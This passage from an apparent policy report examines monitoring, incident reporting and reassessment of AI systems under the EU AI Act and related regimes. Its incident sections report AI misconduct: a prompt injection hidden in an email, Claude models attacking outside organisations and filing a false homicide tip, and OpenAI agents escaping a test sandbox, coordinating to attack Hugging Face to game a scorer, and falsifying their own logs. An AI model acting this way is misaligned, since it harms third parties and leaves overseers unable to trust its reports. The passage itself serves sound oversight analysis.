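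Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death for such a result, and Waymo has driven just short of that. Koopman objected to the company's claims about saving lives in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. Waymo now has a strong case that it reduces injuries, but his objection still applies to deaths.

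The comparison is also weak as a monitoring tool because it combines every software version since the service began. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for its first 10 million miles. It would cause about 13 crashes instead of the expected 7, enough to set off a 5% alarm if someone looked at that release alone. But the published average would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the headline figure would still be 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo says that it evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road, and that more mileage will let it study shorter periods. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

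### The record of medical devices

Medical AI has no equivalent of Waymo's mileage figures. The closest is a study of recalls by Lee and colleagues, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They searched FDA records for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

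The early recalls suggest that a device's first year deserves the closest attention. But the 43% may be somewhat too high, because the FDA had authorised many of these devices too recently for later recalls to have happened. The link with validation does not prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, since the devices differed in other ways. In the United States, a recall often means a software update or a warning to users rather than removal from hospitals.

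The study counts recalls per device because nobody publishes how many patients each device has been used on. A fault has far more chances to appear in a device used on a million patients than in one used on a thousand. A device with no recalls may be safe, or little used, or used by people who do not report its mistakes.

The reports behind such recalls are often poor. In a 2024 study, Handley and colleagues examined 429 safety reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell. In 2025, Babic and colleagues found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports on devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices. The system works best when a device visibly breaks. A radiologist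 who sees one missed tumour cannot tell whether the software has become less accurate or would always have missed that one.

### Who pays for the knowledge

Unlike a test before release, monitoring measures the cases that arrive in use and what doctors and recruiters do with the results, and it can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. It can also measure rare events if enough people use the system and someone counts the events, as with 271 million miles of city traffic, which no developer could have staged on a test track.

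Evidence from monitoring a system in use comes from people outside the company who are exposed to it. Waymo's passengers choose to ride, but its cars also drive beside cyclists who never agreed to take part. Two rules in Article 26 of the EU AI Act require notice but not consent. Employers must tell workers about high-risk AI in the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

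Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the objection to this arrangement that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse deaths during the trial by pointing out that cancer kills people anyway. The comparison is fair on consent, which drug trials require. It is less persuasive on harm, at least for Waymo, because people around its cars seem to have been safer on average than they would have been around human drivers. Patients get no such benefit from a tumour detector that has deteriorated unnoticed.

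The number of people harmed before the provider can recognise the doubling depends largely on what share of failures users report. In the worked example, it is 181 if users report one failure in ten and 36 if they report half.

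## Reporting and investigating incidents

Monitoring counts failures, while an incident investigation establishes why one of them happened. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred, and then to investigate them. Like the monitoring duties, Article 73 probably won't apply to any system before December 2027. The best-documented AI incidents so far therefore show how such investigations proceed, but not how Article 73 works in practice.

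### What counts as serious, and how fast to report it

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms it lists, which range from deaths to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

The word "indirectly" matters because most high-risk systems advise people instead of acting alone. Suppose a tumour detector misses a tumour and a radiologist who trusts it sends the patient home. The software has harmed the patient only through the radiologist's decision, but the definition still covers it.

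The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. It announced a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft is meant to clarify vague terms, separate the duties of different operators and explain how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting rules.

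The draft interprets the fundamental-rights category as covering only significant, large-scale interference with protected rights. A ranking tool that unlawfully marks down older applicants would then cause a serious incident if it did so to thousands of them, but not if it did so to one. The Act sets no such threshold. It requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but does not use the word for breaches of fundamental rights. The narrow reading spares authorities many individual complaints, but a provider that finds one unlawful ranking will often not know how many more there are.

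The deadline depends on the harm:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

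A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants in four countries could therefore fall under the two-day deadline, even though nobody has been physically hurt and the vendor may need weeks to confirm the discrimination.

The text is unclear about whose awareness starts the fifteen-day reporting period, because it counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If an employer notices a problem on 1 March and tells the vendor on 12 March, the vendor may have fifteen days left to report it or only four. Article 26 requires the employer to inform the vendor immediately, which should keep the difference small, but a vendor would be wise to set a deadline for this in the sales contract.

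Makers of medical devices already report deaths and injuries under device law, so they use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's country.

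### The provider investigates first

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority and with any notified body involved.

Article 73(6) protects evidence by barring the provider from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The provider does not need their permission. Because the rule refers to investigations, a vendor that retrains its ranking tool overnight to stop the discrimination could argue that this was a correction, which the same paragraph requires. Although the Act does not spell this out, the sensible course is to save a complete copy of the system before changing anything, so that the vendor can repair the tool in use while investigators work on the copy.

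Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020. It will rarely know the cause of a complicated failure by then, so it has to base its decision on the risk alone and may restrict a system that later turns out not to have caused the incident. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect them.

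### What an authority can demand and order

An authority investigating the ranking tool can examine its documentation and data remotely. Under Article 74(13), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the authority can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess conformity and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

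The general regulation also lets authorities inspect without notice and acquire product samples under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An inspector could therefore open an account posing as an ordinary employer and upload CVs, which avoids the problem of a system behaving differently when it recognises a test.

Many tools depend on a general-purpose model from another company, and the tool's vendor may be unable to explain how the model works. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

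When the Office is itself in charge, it can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any information it gives must be correct. It must answer a formal decision, and the Office can impose periodic penalty payments until it does. The Office can also order the company to keep data and documents, and can appoint outside experts. If the company offers commitments to fix the problem, the Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or misled the Office.

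Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can itself restrict the system. If another member state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

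A system can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Suppose nearly every employer in a region buys the same tool to rank applicants. Its error rate is within the declared limits, but an applicant it wrongly ranks low is shut out of almost every vacancy. Article 82 lets the authority require the operator to remove such a risk even though the system complies. Before requiring this, the authority has to consult the relevant fundamental-rights body, and the Commission reviews the measure. So a provider can't defend itself after an incident just by producing its declaration of conformity. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own laws instead, if those procedures protect people equally well.

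### How investigators find a cause

Suppose a 58-year-old applicant complains that the tool put her 40th out of 60 for a job she was well qualified to do. An investigator could work through five steps:

1. Preserve the exact version of the tool, its settings, its logs and the 60 CVs in the form in which it received them.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events: what the employer entered as the job description, what the recruiter saw on the screen and whom the employer interviewed.
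3. Rerun the case on the preserved version to see whether the applicant comes 40th again.
4. Change one thing, such as her graduation year, and run it again.
5. Examine the people and organisations around the tool, including why the recruiter never looked below the top five and whether the vendor had ignored earlier complaints.

Chance complicates the third and fourth steps. Tools built on language models often generate text partly at random, so the same CV can receive different scores. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of missing it, and the investigator needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, the investigator has to compare two sets of runs rather than two single runs. If the applicant misses the top ten in 90 of 100 reruns with her real graduation year, but in only 60 of 100 with a year two decades later, chance is very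 unlikely to explain the gap. The year clearly matters, but it is not the whole explanation, because she still misses the top ten in most reruns with the later year.

If the vendor of a hiring tool rents its language model and the supplier has replaced that model since the incident without announcing it, the investigator's rerun tests a different tool and may be worthless. Article 73(6) binds the vendor, as provider of the hiring tool, but not the model's supplier. The vendor therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions available or at least announce changes.

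Short log retention causes similar problems. The Act's minimum is six months, so an applicant who learns in the eighth month that software ranked her may find that the employer has deleted the record. The provider keeps its technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system's design and can't show how it ranked a particular applicant.

Investigators need fuller records for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as web browsers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which instructions hidden in an email made the agent reveal sensitive information. An investigator who had only the user's request and the final answer would not see that email. According to the paper, existing incident reports rely mostly on public data and so leave out the agent's written reasoning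 and browsing history.

Anthropic has published an example of changing one factor. During hacking exercises in the summer of 2026, its Claude models reached the real internet and attacked outside organisations. The models may have mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation. To test this explanation, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran Claude Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This result counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because a model may also treat an edited transcript as a test.

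The people around a system often contribute to incidents. Aviation investigators use a classification that runs from pilot error up through supervision to the airline's decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants something similar for AI companies. According to The Decoder, it proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what "motives" drove the AI. An agent's written reasoning offers some evidence of these motives, but it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

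### Blame and candour

An authority under the AI Act investigates the cause of an incident and can also fine the company responsible. Fines give companies a reason to prevent incidents, and the authority's orders can remove a danger quickly. But a company that expects a fine will let its lawyers decide what its engineers may tell the authority.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates investigation from enforcement. It provides for statutory inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. This follows the practice in air accident investigations. The inspectors can still enter premises, take evidence and require answers, and obstructing them is an offence. The government handles enforcement and can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the government,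 or giving it false information, can also be a crime.

Inspectors can only recommend changes, so they need a regulator to force an unwilling company to act. The British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

The AI Act has no equivalent body. Developers of the most capable models have their own incident duties, and Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template for them, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but the Commission can still open a case based on the report.

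### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise held the video and the vehicle's data. It met regulators the next day. By then, more than a hundred of its employees knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

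Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the firm found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging aloud, and that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars to change that software.

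The federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 because its written crash reports had also omitted the dragging. In November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. A smaller penalty from California's utilities regulator brought the total to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

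The technical fault was fairly easy to find and fix. The regulators did not know that they had not seen everything, and they found out only because two agencies compared what Cruise had shown them. The AI Act's rule against altering a system before telling the authorities would not have helped, because Cruise had preserved the evidence. An authority that receives a company's summary of an incident should routinely ask for the complete recording.

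### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic reported a much less harmful incident on 9 October 2026. It had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

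Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's report also covered models that had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

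The police had treated the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it did little damage. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. They also pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report.

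Anthropic controlled nearly all the evidence. The police had the text of the tip, but they had filed it as spam, so they had no reason to ask where it came from, and they could not have seen the instructions behind it. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to the instructions, and it published the account itself. The gap in the instructions explains how the model could submit a form without breaking a rule, but not why it invented a witness or why nobody noticed for so long. A rule against submitting forms would have prevented this incident, but not the others in the same report, in which models got around existing restrictions.

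### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that starts two months earlier:

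| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all use |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overload Artifactory; the security team rebuilds it, which wipes the notes; testing resumes and the agents start a new message board |
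| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity; it links this to Hugging Face and says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. It could reconstruct what the agents had done there, but OpenAI held the records of what they had been trying to do. OpenAI's first public account, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), described models going to extreme lengths to steal the test's solutions.

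Five weeks later the explanation had become more complicated. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and some of those were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded a growing amount of cheating, and that agents tended to adopt one another's goals.

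METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a similar view from the transcripts. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers. This differs from OpenAI's first account and, to some extent, from its second, which still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would deal with theft, but agents trying to fool a scorer would still have a reason to attack whatever might reveal how it works.

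The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, by recording a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR saw were small. Investigators of older software could usually assume that the program they were examining had not edited its own log. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure.

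METR had unusually good access, but OpenAI limited the period it could examine to 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that was not public. METR states that, except where its report says so, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. METR stands by its findings, but admits it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

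The largest gap is in the organisational causes. METR's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May, and that it is still reviewing why. If they had known, they might not have restarted the tests. No outsider has examined why they did not know, which is the most useful question for preventing a repeat.

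The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about a case in May in which thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent each company a request for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

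By late November the Commission had asked the companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

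The Commission has published no findings, and its legal position is uncertain. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, which the Act's exemption for research and testing before sale may cover, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that the duty may not cover future incidents. If they are right, authorities may learn of some later incidents only when the company chooses to tell them or a victim finds out.

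### What one incident can prove

A single incident proves that a failure is possible, which may be reason enough to change a design or stop a test. Since the July 2026 incident, for example, developers can no longer argue that agents in separate test environments would not organise an attack on another company.

Investigating a single incident reveals very little about how often the failure will happen again. If a system has caused one incident in a million uses, the best estimate is one per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000. Usually nobody knows the number of uses, so the calculation needs the routine data that monitoring collects. Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong, so their files leave out all the uses in which nothing went wrong.

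The 700 agents at Hugging Face do not solve this problem, because they did not fail independently. They found a message board that one of them had started, read its messages and joined in. Statistically, this is closer to one failure than to 700, so dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in those tests would not give a reliable failure rate. It also can't show whether another round of the same tests would have produced a larger attack or none.

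## Reassessment after changes, at expiry and on a schedule

Most reassessments are prompted by a change to the system, a certificate that is about to expire or a review date set by law, rather than by an incident. After a change, somebody has to decide whether the system is still the one that passed the original assessment. An expiry date or a review date forces a check even when nobody has noticed a change.

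### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the only user is an employer that already has the system.

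The word "affect" causes most of the difficulty. Nearly every round of retraining changes a system's accuracy a little, and the definition does not distinguish improvements from losses. Recital 128 in the Act's preamble, as Ferrario quotes it, is also broader than the article. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, while the article requires that compliance "is affected". A provider often can't tell whether compliance is affected without testing the new version, so it has to do much of the reassessment to find out whether it needs one.

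Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department then uses the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

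| Change | Reason to reassess | Reason not to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Nobody assessed it for managers or accountants | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same software |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The vendor can plan for routine retraining |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people get interviews | The vendor provided these settings |
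| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | The old test results describe a different model | The vendor may have planned the upgrade |

Unless the vendor planned for it in detail, the new language model seems the clearest case for reassessment, because little of the old test evidence still applies. Whether the wider range of vacancies calls for reassessment depends on the vendor's instructions. If they limit the tool to entry-level jobs, the retailer has changed the tool's purpose without altering the software.

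When a product is reassessed after a change, the Commission's non-binding "Blue Guide" to EU product rules allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents for aspects that the change does not affect. This works better for a lift with a new door than for a retrained model, because retraining may have changed the results for a group of people nobody was considering.

The vendor of a hiring tool decides for itself whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, however, a face-recognition company with a certificate must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

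artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that they include lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software already does.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose the maker of a tumour detector releases twelve monthly updates, each raising the miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point. No update looks important beside the previous version, but together they raise the miss rate from 1% to 2.2%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, although this would add to providers' costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series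 in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and all three would benefit from its general advice to keep routine updates outside the regime. The advice still has some merit, because a company that fears a new assessment may delay a useful fix. Comparing every update with the version originally assessed, as well as with the previous one, would catch much of the gradual decline at little cost.

### Changes planned in advance

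A provider can avoid some later assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must determine the changes in advance and describe them in the technical documentation, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes any planned change, so scheduled retraining of a system that does not learn by itself should not require a new assessment either.

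The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea, the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
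- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria, and release the update to users.
- The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version meets the criteria.

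In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that analyses patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. A new version that does exactly this falls within the plan. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before advertising this, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

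The FDA and EU schemes differ mainly in who reviews the plan. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before the device reaches patients. In the EU, a notified body can do the same for face recognition, but the vendor of a hiring tool approves its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor could write "periodic retraining to improve performance" and later claim that it had planned almost any change. A market surveillance authority could reply that the phrase determines nothing in advance, but by then employers would already have used the new version.

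Even a precise plan covers only its own system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The maker of the first program retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for older patients. Its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward program receives inputs outside the range its maker tested. The ward program's warnings may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither change is a substantial modification of a single system. The hospital may be the only organisation that knows the two programs are connected, so it would have to test them together.

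### Deciding whether it is still the same system

Ferrario's triage case shows how quickly a system can come to differ from the version originally assessed. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of emergency patients, the provider repeatedly retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of what would have produced a different result, such as the patient being ten years older with a lower illness score. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers modify the system through a programming interface, outside the provider's direct oversight.

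A review of patient records later finds that the explanations have become circular and no longer help doctors talk to families. The system's accuracy is stable, so the provider insists it is the same system. Many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive. Twelve healthcare institutions in the country have bought licences.

The outbreak alone would not have triggered a reassessment under the AI Act, however badly the software performed during it, because Article 3(23) covers only changes to the system. The retraining and the new features could trigger one. The hospital's modifications could too, and the hospital would then become the provider of its own version. By this stage, it may be impossible to tell which change caused which effect.

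Ferrario proposes a criterion taken from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, *trustworthiness profile* and *trustworthiness level*. The profile is a list of commitments, for example on accuracy, fairness and explanations, that define what working properly means for this system. The level is a score for how well the system meets them. In the triage case, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for them. Stable accuracy is not enough to make it the same system, because accuracy was only one of the commitments.

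The criterion would make providers write down measurable commitments before any dispute arises. Its weaknesses are mostly in the score. If the score had to stay exactly the same, almost every update would create a new system. Ferrario therefore divides the scores into bands and ignores changes within a band. But a tiny fall across a boundary then triggers a reassessment, while a larger fall within a band does not. Someone also has to choose the boundaries and the weight of each commitment, and Ferrario accepts that designers will choose differently.

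Combining everything into one score can also hide a serious fault. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one commitment if the others remained high. The AI Act's requirements apply separately, so a gain in speed or accuracy does not excuse software that has started to triage older patients badly. Because any unplanned change to the profile creates a new system, a provider might leave a fairness constraint out of the profile to avoid reassessment. Ferrario offers the criterion as a way of thinking about audits, not as a tested compliance procedure, and it is more useful that way.

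If each of the twelve institutions has adapted its copy, evidence from one may not apply to the others. Ferrario points out that the Act contains no test for when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system.

### Systems already on sale

The amended Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from the Act if it was on the market before the high-risk rules took effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The missing test matters for these older systems because their exemption depends on whether two copies are of the same type and model.

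Selling one copy of a high-risk AI system before the rules take effect exempts later sales from them. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the exemption lasts only "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". After a significant design change, the system must meet all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment.

The preamble does not say how to treat a design that has changed, but not significantly. The original Act's preamble addresses this by treating a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is defined by comparison with the system's initial conformity assessment, which an exempt hiring tool has never had. Such a tool also has no list of planned changes, and perhaps no clear record of its original purpose. A sensible vendor would archive the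 exact version on sale on 1 December 2027, the day before the rules apply to hiring tools, with its instructions and test results, so that it could later show whether and how the tool had changed.

The exemption also rewards companies for leaving old designs alone. If a vendor discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool marks down older applicants, redesigning it could make the whole Act apply. Discrimination law still gives the vendor a reason to act. But ending the exemption on a single day would have required every existing system to be assessed at once, with unfinished standards and few assessors. Many vendors will also have to change their tools before long. For example, a tool that runs on a rented language model has to change when the supplier withdraws that model.

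For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A supermarket chain using an unchanged older tool sold only to private employers has no deadline.

### Certificates that run out

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, and each extension requires a reassessment.

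Between these dates, the notified body carries out surveillance audits to check that the provider still follows the approved quality system. The amended Article 43(3) applies the same surveillance rules to AI in regulated products. Annex VII sets no interval between audits, but EU medical device law requires at least one every 12 months. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The provider can appeal the decision.

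deVadoss criticises the AI Act because its duties after sale have "no expiry". This overlooks the certificates, but it is true of most Annex III systems, which never receive one. A hiring tool's declaration of conformity has no end date. If the vendor assesses the tool in 2027 and never substantially modifies it, employers could still be using it in 2040 on the strength of that assessment, although the vendor would have to keep monitoring it.

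Under deVadoss's alternative, every approval would state how long it lasts, how the company will monitor the system and what will replace the system if it fails. Using the system after the expiry date would breach a duty set out in the company's own filing, so a court would not need to ask whether continued use was reasonable. deVadoss compares this with American airworthiness certificates, which stay in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

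A drawback of a fixed term is that assessors must spend time on products that nobody has changed or complained about. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit on medical device certificates with periodic reviews scaled to the risk of the device. For AI, expiry matters most when the provider has stopped updating the software. A company that replaces its model every year will usually have to deal with the rules on changes long before a four-year certificate expires.

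### Periodic safety reports for medical devices

Article 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above to prepare a *periodic safety update report*. In it, they must summarise the data they have collected since the device went on sale, describe any corrective action, and conclude whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. They must also give sales figures, an estimate of how many people the device has been used on and, where practicable, how often it is used.

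The manufacturer of a class IIb tumour detector must update the report at least once a year, and the manufacturer of a class IIa detector at least every two years. Manufacturers of class III and implantable devices must submit their reports to the notified body, which adds its own evaluation. Manufacturers of other devices make the report available to the notified body and, on request, to authorities.

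The usage estimates are the figures that researchers who study recalls lack, but manufacturers do not have to publish the reports.

The AI Act requires continuous monitoring but no regular report of this kind, so the vendor of a hiring tool can satisfy Article 72 without sending anyone a yearly summary.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City sets a fixed schedule for reassessing hiring tools. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

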